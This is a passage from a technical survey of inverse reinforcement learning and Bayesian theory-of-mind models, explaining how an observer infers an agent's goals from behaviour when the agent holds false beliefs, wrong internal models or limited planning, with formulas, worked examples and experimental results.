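In 2017, Baker and colleagues published a fuller analysis with different competing models. Its first experiment has the same design and participant description as the earlier one, so it probably uses the same data and is not an independent replication. The second experiment reversed the problem. Its 176 participants, recruited online, could not see the food carts and had to infer from the agent's path where each one stood. They knew that the agent preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case the agent looked into the north hall,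 went on to the west hall, and came back to eat in the north. Most participants inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and that the agent had found the Afghan cart closed in the west.

The correlations with people's judgements in the two experiments, cross-validated to avoid rewarding models with more adjustable parameters, were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
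| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second and third models fail at inferring beliefs for different reasons. The second assumes the student already knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building. Such a student would not walk there only to turn back, so the model has to treat the detour as a series of slips. The third assumes that walking takes no effort. The student might then as well look everywhere, and a detour would be weak evidence of what the student expected to find.

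The last model adds up cues such as movement towards a truck, with weights fitted to people's ratings, without representing mental states. It predicts the belief ratings as well as the full model does, which weakens the case that people must be simulating a planner when they judge beliefs in these scenes. But its predictions mostly fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and it predicts desire ratings worst of the four models. It also needed 48 new weights for the second experiment, while the full model used the same structure in both.

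The full model's high score on desires also comes mainly from predicting differences between types of scene. The scenes in the first experiment fall into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and returns". Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's estimates had almost no relation to them. Belief ratings did vary with the exact layout, and the model captured part of that variation.

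Beliefs are harder to judge than desires, both for people and for the model. Reaching for a glass shows what someone wants, but no movement shows as clearly what they think is in the glass.

These experiments test whether the model agrees with human observers, who could all be wrong together. The student was a coloured shape and had no real preferences to check the answers against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to be more rational than they really are. Five of the 78 animations hint at the difficulty, because the student took a needlessly long way round to look at the far spot, which made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires in the model. These animations produced most of the model's worst misses in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

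Some later work still uses joint inference but leaves out false beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly, so only the observer is uncertain. The program lists every combination of goal and starting state and, after each action, multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of that action given that combination. This is much simpler because the observer doesn't have to track the agent's beliefs separately from the actual world, but this approach could not explain the student's trip around the building as a search for a truck that wasn't there.

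### Wrong ideas about how actions work

The student's mistake ended as soon as the far parking spot came into view, but a mistake about how actions work can last much longer. A driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice will brake too late at every junction, and may never work out why. The observer needs both the driver's internal model and the real transition probabilities to explain this behaviour.

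Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set up the problem in this general form. Their observer starts without the reward function *R*, the agent's internal model *P*ₐ or the real transition probabilities *P*, and adjusts all three to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. Apart from a term for where each recording starts, the quantity to maximise is

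$$\sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,R,P_A) \;+\; \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where π is the agent's policy under the soft values of maximum entropy IRL. The agent's choices depend on its rewards and on what it thinks will happen, while what happens next depends only on the real world.

Herman and colleagues wanted to learn more from small datasets. Demonstrations mostly show good behaviour, so they contain few examples of what goes wrong when someone acts differently. But if hikers always go around a wood, an observer can suspect that walking through it is difficult, even if the data include no attempts to do so.

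A test of estimating rewards and transition probabilities together used a grid laid over a satellite image. A simulated agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 in open terrain but only 0.3 in forest, so it had to weigh shorter routes against more reliable ones. Joint estimation gave more accurate transition probabilities than estimating them from the recorded moves alone, and needed far fewer demonstrations for a good fit. The advantage persisted when the results were transferred to a second satellite image.

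In these experiments, however, the agent knew the true transition probabilities, and the observer assumed that it did. This assumption let the observer treat every recorded outcome as evidence about the agent's beliefs as well as about the world. Without it, the outcomes show only how the world works, and the observer has to infer both the agent's rewards and its internal model from its actions alone.

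### Learning beliefs from known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoid part of this problem by first having the observer watch people pursue goals it already knows. If someone is trying to reach a marked target and keeps steering past it, the observer can work out what they think the controls do. It can then use this internal model to infer goals it doesn't know. The approach assumes that the internal model stays the same, which suits someone who has had some practice but still finds the controls awkward.

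Their algorithm fits a table or neural network of soft values *Qᵢ* for each known task *i*, together with one internal model *T* that all the tasks share. It minimises

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_i(a\mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first term is small when the values make the person's recorded actions probable. In the second term, δ*ᵢ* is the difference between *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) and the value that the soft Bellman equation gives for the known rewards and the internal model *T*. The number ρ sets the weight of these differences. The algorithm never uses the real outcomes of the person's actions to fit *T*, because the person may have expected different ones.

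Knowing the person's goals doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Reddy and colleagues point out that, with only one task, an absurdly optimistic internal model, in which the person always expects to land on the target at the next step, can fit the data as well as the right one. They propose two remedies. The first is to use several tasks with different targets, so that one set of beliefs has to explain behaviour that heads in many directions. The second is to assume that the person always expects a result that one of the available actions would really produce. Someone who presses "left" may expect the result of "up", but not a jump across the screen.

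In simulations on a grid of 49 squares, the user's keys were scrambled, so that "left" might move the user down. The estimated internal models became more accurate with more tasks. The second remedy helped when the scrambling was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied from place to place. Another simulated user steered a sliding object as if inertia didn't exist, and kept overshooting the target. The algorithm correctly inferred from these failures that the user believed objects stop as soon as nobody is pushing them.

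Reddy and colleagues then tried to infer unknown rewards from users with scrambled keys. Maximum causal entropy IRL did badly when it assumed that the users understood the controls, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimated internal model instead. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which estimated the rewards and the internal model together, did better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage approach. Known goals give the two-stage approach a large advantage, but an observer outside an experiment may not have them.

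Reddy and colleagues studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The nine possible landing sites provided the nine known tasks. The researchers represented the players' internal model as a weighted mixture of 100 random settings of the game's physics, and looked for the mixture that best explained how people played. The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

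They used this finding to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program worked out what the player expected to happen and chose the action that would come closest to it under the real physics. With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

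The improvement shows that the estimated model was useful, but not that the players believed it. Someone who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls, but whose fingers can't keep up, would play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues mention a related possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might make the game easier whatever the player believes. A model fitted to each player's own games was the same as the one fitted to earlier players' games, so the study is better evidence of a difficulty the players shared than of individual beliefs.

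### Inverse rational control

The food-truck model infers the student's beliefs about the state of the world, assuming that the student knows how the world works. Reddy and colleagues assume instead that the person can see the state but may be wrong about how the world works, and they infer those beliefs. Real foraging animals may be wrong about both, and researchers cannot ask them what they want.

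Zhengwei Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, combine the two and infer the rewards as well. They assume that an animal acts rationally given its own, possibly false, model of the task. Behaviour that looks poor to the experimenter can therefore be the best available under that model.

Their example is an animal with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue about whether food is there. The animal can wait, walk between the boxes, or press a button to open the one beside it. The experimenter knows the true rates at which food comes and goes, but not the rates that the animal assumes or how much it minds walking and pressing.

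A simulated forager shows how a wrong model repeatedly produces false beliefs. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the forager assumed 0.20 and 0.10. Three steps after emptying the box, if it hasn't looked at the light, the forager estimates the probability of new food at 0.44, when it is actually 0.37. It therefore tends to come back a little too early. After a long absence, it underestimates the probability of food, expecting 0.67 when the true figure is 0.75.

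The program recovers the forager's assumptions by alternating between two steps. It uses its current estimates of the forager's internal model and rewards to infer what the forager believed at each moment. It then adjusts those estimates to make the observed actions more probable given the inferred beliefs. After 5,000 time steps of data, the estimates were close to the forager's true settings, and the inferred beliefs rose and fell with its actual beliefs.

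The estimated settings weren't exact, though. Zhengwei Wu and colleagues describe how a higher cost for pressing the button can offset an expectation of more food, so that the animal presses about as often. When they simulated a second forager with the estimated settings, it chose actions, divided its time and spaced its button presses much as the first one had. They present this as a success, which it is for predicting behaviour, but it also means that two foragers with somewhat different beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart.

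The 2018 method assumes that the experimenter sees every clue the animal sees. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) removed this assumption, because some of the noise in perception arises inside the nervous system, where the experimenter can't see it. It also replaced a few discrete choices with continuous movement. In its task, a "firefly" appears briefly somewhere on a virtual plain. The agent has to steer to where it was and stop there, judging its own speed only from how the ground seems to flow past.

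Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network to act well under a family of internal models and rewards, because solving this problem separately for each internal model would take far too long. The network takes the settings of the internal model and reward as an extra input, so it can imitate any agent in the family. To find the settings that best explain an agent's path, the program samples many sequences of what the agent might have perceived, averages over them, and adjusts the settings to make the agent's actions more probable. The estimates closely matched the true settings of simulated agents.

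Simulations of this kind show that the computation works when the demonstrator is one of the agents in the family, but they can't show that animals belong to that family. Pitkow describes later work with the same group that moves towards a more independent test. The researchers trained an artificial neural network to forage, inferred its beliefs from its behaviour, and found corresponding patterns in its internal activity. Nobody had programmed those beliefs into the network, but the test still didn't involve an animal.

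Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found direct evidence that animals act on wrong internal models. They studied rhesus monkeys using a brain-machine interface, which turns brain activity into movement. From the activity of many neurons, they estimated how each monkey expected the interface to respond. The mismatch between these expectations and how it actually responded explained roughly 65 per cent of the monkeys' movement errors. An observer who treated all those errors as random noise would have missed their main cause. This method requires neural recordings, whereas an IRL observer usually has only the behaviour.

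In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*, monkeys chose when and where to look for food. They relied on more than their record of past rewards, and understood that waiting longer improves the chance of finding food. This supports attributing such knowledge to foragers, as inverse rational control does, but leaves open whether the method would correctly recover what a particular monkey wants and wrongly believes.

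### When the record omits what the expert saw

In the cases so far, the demonstrator lacks information. An expert can also look mistaken because the observer lacks information that the expert had.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include the measurements. Similar patients therefore seem to receive different treatments, and an ordinary IRL program infers that B is better and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time. With a Boltzmann choice model and β = 1, it would estimate that B is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than A for every patient. That is wrong for the patients with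 low blood pressure and probably understates the advantage of B for the others.

A POMDP doesn't solve this problem. It describes an agent who can't see everything, while these doctors saw what they needed and only the record is incomplete. Benac and colleagues therefore ask how much hidden information there would have to be for the doctors' choices to look optimal. They give each patient's history *n* a set of adjustments *zₙ* to the rewards, and look for the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions fit:

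$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\; \sum_n \lVert z_n\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n,t}\big\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*_{\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\rVert \le \zeta$$

Here *x* is the recorded part of the patient's condition, π* is the best policy under the adjusted rewards, and the sum in the constraint measures how far the recorded actions depart from π*. ζ sets how much mismatch to tolerate. The method is ordinary IRL if no adjustments are made. The size of the adjustments matters because, without a limit, they could make any sequence of treatments look optimal.

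The size of the adjustments can be misleading, because a program could make them tiny and then multiply them by a huge weight inside the reward function. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing how the adjustments enter the reward. Each one adds to or subtracts from the reward of an action in a limited region of recorded conditions. It counts once per patient rather than once per decision, because a single unrecorded fact, such as an allergy, may affect a whole course of treatment.

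The algorithm first fits an ordinary reward function with all the adjustments at zero. It then freezes this function and adds only the adjustments needed to explain the remaining behaviour. This order keeps the algorithm from attributing behaviour to hidden information when the recorded data could explain it.

Benac and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and real intensive care records. They report that the adjustments grew in proportion to the amount of missing information and changed little when the missing feature was unimportant. The adjustments also separated cases by the hidden circumstances behind the decisions. Researchers can't tell from the adjustments what information was missing, but a large total is a reason to collect better data or to treat the inferred rewards with caution.

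The calculation depends on trusting the experts. If the doctors in the example had never measured blood pressure and simply disagreed about the best treatment, the dataset would look the same, and the algorithm would report their disagreement as missing information. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors would read the same data as evidence of error. Notes on which tests each doctor ordered and read would help distinguish missing information from error, just as it helps to know whether the walker could see that café A was open.

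## Limited planning: agents that search briefly, change their minds or fail

Someone can know every relevant fact and still fail, because working out what to do takes effort. Suppose a walker sets off for the far café, which takes only cash, gets ten steps along the canal, and then goes home to fetch a wallet. Most people watching would guess what had happened, but an observer using the Boltzmann model with β = 1 would not. That model assumes the walker has already worked out the best route and departs from it only through independent slips. The best route starts with fetching the wallet, so each step along the canal wastes two steps, one out and one back. If every step has a reward of −1, each slip has a probability of 0.12 under the model, and ten in a row have a probability of less than one in a billion.

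This observer will prefer almost any explanation in which the walker meant to turn round. Even if only one walker in a thousand goes out just to look at the canal, the observer will favour the canal over the café by nearly half a million to one. If the observer's model instead includes planning, and walkers forget about money on one trip in twenty, a single lapse accounts for all ten steps, and the café becomes about fifty times as likely as the canal.

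### Plans that people abandon

People also abandon plans that they worked out correctly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as evidence that the person prefers to smoke may predict their behaviour well but fail to infer what they value.

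Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*). The constant *k* sets how steeply delay reduces value. With *k* = 1 and steps of one day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because the later payment is worth only 55. When both payments are 30 days further away, the same person prefers the 110 dollars, which is now worth 3.44 against 3.23, but changes their mind when the first payment is due. Exponential discounting, which uses the factor γ, never produces such a reversal, because each extra day shrinks a reward by the same proportion. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), it is the only form of discounting that rules these reversals out.

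An agent with shifting priorities also needs some view of what it will do later. Evans and colleagues calculate the value of an action as

$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where *U* is the reward, *s'* the next state and *a'* the action that the agent expects to take there. A "naive" agent predicts *a'* using its present priorities, as if the delay were still *d* + 1. A "sophisticated" agent knows that the delay will be zero by then, and predicts what it will really do.

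In their main example, Alice can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose that doughnuts are worth 6 to her, the café is worth 10, and *k* = 1. The nearer doughnut shop is 8 steps away, the other is 9, and the café is 11 steps away on a route past the second shop. At the start, the café is worth 10/12 = 0.83, the nearer shop 0.67 and the second shop 0.60, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. Nine steps later she is at the second shop's door. Doughnuts are now worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3.3, so she goes into the shop. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She takes a detour of 13 steps that avoids the second shop, because the café is worth 0.71 to her by that route, more than either doughnut shop is worth at the start.

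Alice's walk makes no sense for someone with steady preferences. If she wanted doughnuts, the other shop was closer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept going. Evans and colleagues' program computes the probability of every combination of rewards, beliefs, noise, discount rate and agent type on a grid. From two doughnut choices and one café choice, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

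Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. Their other experiments give clearer support. When 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had already seen it choose the café twice, they rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's and avoiding temptation as the best explanation for one like Beth's.

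Without that background, both people and the model favoured other explanations. Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have liked the second one better. Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop on her route without knowing it had closed. With the distances above, temptation explains Alice's route only if the café is worth between 8 and 18 to her. The model spreads its prior over all the values the café might have, and most of them predict a different walk, which makes the temptation explanation less probable.

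### Searching a little, then acting

Alice's priorities shift, but she plans her whole remaining route at every step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents who plan only part of the way ahead. Its main test is a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent in a maze wants one of three gems, some of which are behind doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. An agent that uses its only key too early can make the gem permanently unreachable.

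The model agent plans as follows:

1. Draw a search budget at random. This is the number of states that the agent will consider before it acts, and the usual settings give an average of 38.
2. Search for a route with a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that extends whichever route looks shortest overall. The estimated total for a state *s* is *c*(*s*), the cost of getting there, plus *h*(*s*, *g*), a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal *g*. The agent picks the next state to consider with probability proportional to $e^{-(c(s)+h(s,g))/\nu}$, where ν sets how random the search is.
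3. When the budget runs out, adopt the route to the last state considered, even if it stops short of the goal.
4. Follow this partial plan. Search again only when it ends or something unexpected happens.

Many of the failures come from the rough guess, which in the maze is the distance to the gem ignoring doors. States near the gem therefore look promising, and a short search can lead the agent to use a key to get closer when it should have collected two more keys first.

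The observer has to run this process backwards. Given observations *o*, the probability of a goal is

$$P(g\mid o) \;\propto\; P(g)\sum_{\text{plans}} P(\text{plans}\mid g)\,P(o\mid \text{plans})$$

There are far too many possible sequences of partial plans to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, approximates the sum with a particle filter, which follows a limited number of concrete hypotheses as the evidence comes in:

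1. Create a set of hypotheses, called particles. Each has a goal drawn from the prior and, so far, no plan.
2. After each new observation, move every hypothetical agent on by one step. If its plan still covers that step, this takes almost no work. If not, run a new short search.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle were right.
4. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one, so that heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.
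5. If necessary, revive lost possibilities. The program may propose a different goal for a particle, or a new plan from about the moment when the old one stopped matching the agent's movements. It accepts or rejects the proposal with the same kind of probability ratio that PolicyWalk uses.
6. Add up the weights of the particles that share each goal, and divide by the total.

Suppose the observer has ten particles for each gem, and the hypothetical agents in seven of the blue particles, two of the yellow and one of the red have moved as the real agent did. If the other particles have almost no weight left, the blue gem has a probability of about 0.7. Each particle contains a plan covering several steps, so a few matching moves can be strong evidence for that plan.

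### Accuracy, speed and failed plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with two versions of Bayesian IRL, both of which combined a Boltzmann choice model with values computed in advance. The ordinary version sampled states from the whole problem. The "oracle" version was given the states that the test agents would visit and concentrated on those. This information would not be available in real use, but it makes the oracle a demanding benchmark. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through a trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

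| Problem | Possible goals | Approximate states | Plan search | Ordinary Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (deliver a passenger) | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 10⁵ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block Words (spell a word with blocks) | 5 | 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Intrusion Detection (attack servers) | 20 | 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

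Ordinary Bayesian IRL did best on the tiny taxi problem, but was no better than guessing in the maze and the server problem because its values never converged. The running times are only a rough guide, since the programs were written in different languages and ran on different computers. The number of states visited is a fairer measure. In the maze, plan search visited about 2,100 states and ordinary Bayesian IRL visited about 250,000.

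The oracle version ranked the true goal first more often than plan search in all four problems at this stage. A rival approach that computes an optimal plan for every goal at every step also did so, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation as plan search. Plan search gave more useful probabilities, however. Halfway through the Block Words trajectories, it ranked the right word first 84 per cent of the time and gave it an average probability of 0.83. The oracle version ranked the right word first 80 per cent of the time but gave it an average probability of only 0.29.

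Most of the test problems also had no way to fail permanently, so the table provides little evidence about failed plans. In one maze example, an agent picks up one key, walks past two others, and opens the first of two doors in front of the blue gem, but has no key for the second. Plan search eventually infers that the blue gem is the goal. The oracle version favours the red gem throughout, and the probabilities it assigns stop changing once the key is used, because the agent can no longer reach any gem and every action is equally useless. The rival approach assumes that every goal is still achievable, and returns to giving all three gems equal probability.

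In a pilot study with ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, plan search matched people's average judgements better than the oracle version did (correlations of 0.89 and 0.51, respectively). The study had only eight participants according to the main text, and five according to the supplement.

The accuracy tests also favoured plan search, because the inefficient trajectories came from the same kind of agent that the observer assumed, with the same settings. But plan search still did reasonably well on problems solved by five people, ranking their true goals first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in Block Words. It did much worse, at 43 per cent, when simulated agents in Block Words used a cruder estimate of distance than the observer assumed. These agents behaved so erratically that even an observer that assumed the correct estimate did badly.

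### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

The agent in Sequential Inverse Plan Search always does what it planned, so the observer can explain an unplanned step only as an observation error. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake. An agent may take an unintended action, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one and try to spell "paer" instead of "pear".

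In two experiments, 18 people judged goals in the maze and 27 judged goals in Block Words. The full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 and 0.86 respectively, more closely than those of the Boltzmann model or of versions with one kind of mistake removed. When the agent spelled "paer", people still thought it wanted "pear", and the full model inferred the same goal. The Boltzmann model favoured words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

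The full model was not best for every kind of mistake. In the maze, models with only action errors did slightly better on trajectories that contained only action errors. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model matched people well even when the agent planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because undoing those planning mistakes took only one or two moves, so random slips could explain them. Likewise, if the mistake in the wallet example were one step long instead of ten, the Boltzmann observer would still favour the café by more than a hundred to one.

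The researchers chose each model's settings to match people's judgements as closely as possible. In Block Words, they chose from 48 combinations for the full model but only six for the Boltzmann model. The full model usually still matched people better when they compared the models' second-best settings, third-best settings and so on, so having more combinations probably doesn't explain its lead.

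People could often infer a goal even when they could not say what had gone wrong. They noticed 81 per cent of mistakes in the maze and 70 per cent in Block Words, but correctly identified action mistakes only 20 per cent of the time.

### Estimating how far someone thinks ahead

In these models the observer averages over the budget, but it can also estimate the budget, for instance to decide what help a person needs. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the orange one is hard to find. This agent might only need a hint about the first turning. The Boltzmann model can't explain why the agent chooses the blue star only in hard mazes if the best routes are equally long in easy and hard ones, because its probabilities depend on how good an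 option is, not how hard it is to find.

Their model gives each agent or group *i* a distribution over budgets *n*:

$$P(a\mid s) = \sum_{n} P(n\mid i)\; P(a\mid s, R, n)$$

The observer fits this distribution together with the reward *R*, which would normally require running the planner again for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using "anytime" algorithms, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. A 20-step search has already produced the answers an agent would reach after 1, 2 or 19 steps, so the whole sum takes little more computation than its last term.

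In a simulated maze, the model recovered the budgets of five agents almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of their moves, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. This was an ideal case because the agents followed exactly the search process that the model assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards.

The gains were much smaller with real people. In nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour for another to pick out, the model identified the colour 84.0 per cent of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, against 83.9 per cent for a Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version. In chess, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, and the best competing model 43.8 per cent. The inferred budgets were more informative than these scores suggest,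 as they rose with the strength of the player and the opponent, and with the time allowed per move. But the researchers could assume that the players wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can separate an unknown goal from an unknown budget.

A person may also think further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, trained several planners that shared one reward but added it up over different numbers of steps. Another program then learned which mixture of these planners best matched people's choices in each situation. On new episodes, the method correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in a simulated road-crossing task with 52 participants and 72 per cent in a driving task with 47. Standard adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training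 one program to imitate people and another to detect the imitation, correctly predicted 55 and 63 per cent.

Some of that gain may have little to do with foresight, because the last stage fits the mixture directly to people's actions, and any set of varied planners might have helped. However, the estimated planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity, which suggests that it captures something about the participants.

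### When to watch someone else

*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, July 2026) uses Sequential Inverse Plan Search to model how people decide whether watching someone else is worthwhile when they could act instead. Participants had to reach a treasure chest in a small grid. A barrier could block the way, and only one of several wizards had the amulet that opened it. Players lost 3 points for moving and 5 for visiting a wizard. They could instead lose 1 point to watch another character take a step, and that character might already know where the amulet was.

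The model compares the cost of acting now with the expected cost of watching character *j* first:

$$Q_j = \sum_i p_i\,\big[\,c\,T_i + C_i\,\big]$$

Each hypothesis *i* combines a goal and a belief that the character might have, and *pᵢ* is its probability given the character's moves so far. *Tᵢ* is the number of further steps before the character's path would reveal the right wizard or rule the hypothesis out. *c* is the cost of watching one step, and *Cᵢ* is what the player would still have to spend afterwards.

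Suppose the player loses one point per step and would lose 40 points by searching alone. The other character may be heading for the amulet, in which case the player could watch for 4 steps and then lose only 20 more points. Otherwise, the player would watch for 6 steps and still lose 40 more. If the probability that the character is heading for the amulet is 0.6, watching first loses an average of 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 46 = 32.8 points, which is better than searching alone. At a probability of 0.1, the average loss is 43.8 points, so the player should start searching immediately.

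Ying and colleagues ran four experiments, with 298 participants after exclusions. They used the same model settings throughout and did not fit them to people's behaviour. The model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with what people did at between 0.90 and 0.95. On a stricter measure, which also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low, it scored 0.89 out of 1. Versions that ignored the other characters' goals and beliefs, or ignored the costs, scored at most 0.21.

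The last experiment paired an expert with a novice who had to try the wizards one by one. People watched the novice when there were few wizards and the novice stood near one, because its next move after the visit would show whether it had found the amulet. When there were many wizards, people watched the expert, because one visit by the novice revealed little.

People still watched and moved more than the model predicted, perhaps because they were curious or doubted their own reading of the characters. The study uses the earlier method's particle filter, with one particle for every combination of goal and belief, but assumes that the characters plan almost perfectly given what they know. It therefore supports the idea that people weigh what they could learn from someone's goals and beliefs, but doesn't test whether they allow for short-sighted planning.

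### What a richer planner costs

Planning further ahead quickly takes more computation. With two options at every step, there are about a thousand possible sequences of ten actions and a million of twenty. An observer may have to repeat the search for every goal, belief and search budget. Sequential Inverse Plan Search reduces this work by extending a plan only when an observation requires it. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) returned to a Boltzmann model but calculated values only for the states that a team visited, reusing earlier searches. The model's goal inferences correlated with people's at 0.96.

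Most of these methods also need a short list of possible goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list with programs that describe a task's steps and constraints. This allows many more goals, but the observer has to search through far more possibilities.

A richer planner needs more computation, but the harder problem is that it gives the observer more ways to explain any behaviour. In the wallet example, the conclusion depends on how often walkers forget about money. If they forget on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in twenty, looking at the canal becomes twice as likely a goal as going to the café. The observer can't learn the rate of forgetting from one walk. A wrong model of planning may also fit the behaviour well when combined with a strange reward. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who pay attention to only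 part of the road. An IRL program that assumes full attention might explain their routes by adding a reward for driving over ice.

An observer who allows for any possible planner can't tell from behaviour how much is due to the planner and how much to the reward. Even modest extensions to the planning model make inference harder. For example, someone learning a task may plan better each day, so the observer can't treat early and late choices alike. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that an observer can still infer such a person's preferences under some assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

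A careful planner and a hasty one will behave alike if the best first step also looks best to someone who thinks only one step ahead, so it can help to choose a task in which they would act differently. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated a task in which the agent pays to uncover hidden rewards before choosing a path through a tree. They calculated how much they could expect to learn about the agent's planning depth and memory from each size of tree. No single tree was best on every measure. The calculation was slow, so they trained a neural network to approximate it. The approach is better suited to a laboratory, where a researcher can set the task, than to analysing recordings of what people happened to do.

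## What behaviour alone cannot reveal, and what extra assumptions buy

A well-chosen task can separate two particular explanations of what someone does, but many others will still fit. Rawat and Rust give a formula for how many unknowns an observer faces. With 10 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 30 free numbers, because the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. Their formula gives 431 unknowns behind that policy: one discount factor, 30 rewards and 400 probabilities for what the person believes each action will do.

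The count is rough because it treats one reward in each state as known and ignores that the believed probabilities for each action have to add up to one. Without these shortcuts the total is 401. Either way, the observer could learn only the 30 numbers in the policy, even from unlimited data.

Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns by assuming a discount factor and assuming that the person knows the true transition probabilities, which researchers can measure. They must still infer 40 rewards from 30 numbers, so ten rewards remain free, one for each state.

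### Rewards that make no difference until the world changes

The free numbers have a precise form, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999 and called reward shaping. Choose any number *h*(*s*) for each state and replace the reward *R* with

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The agent now gets a bonus for moving into a state and loses it on the next step. This changes the total reward for every course of action from the same starting point by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before.

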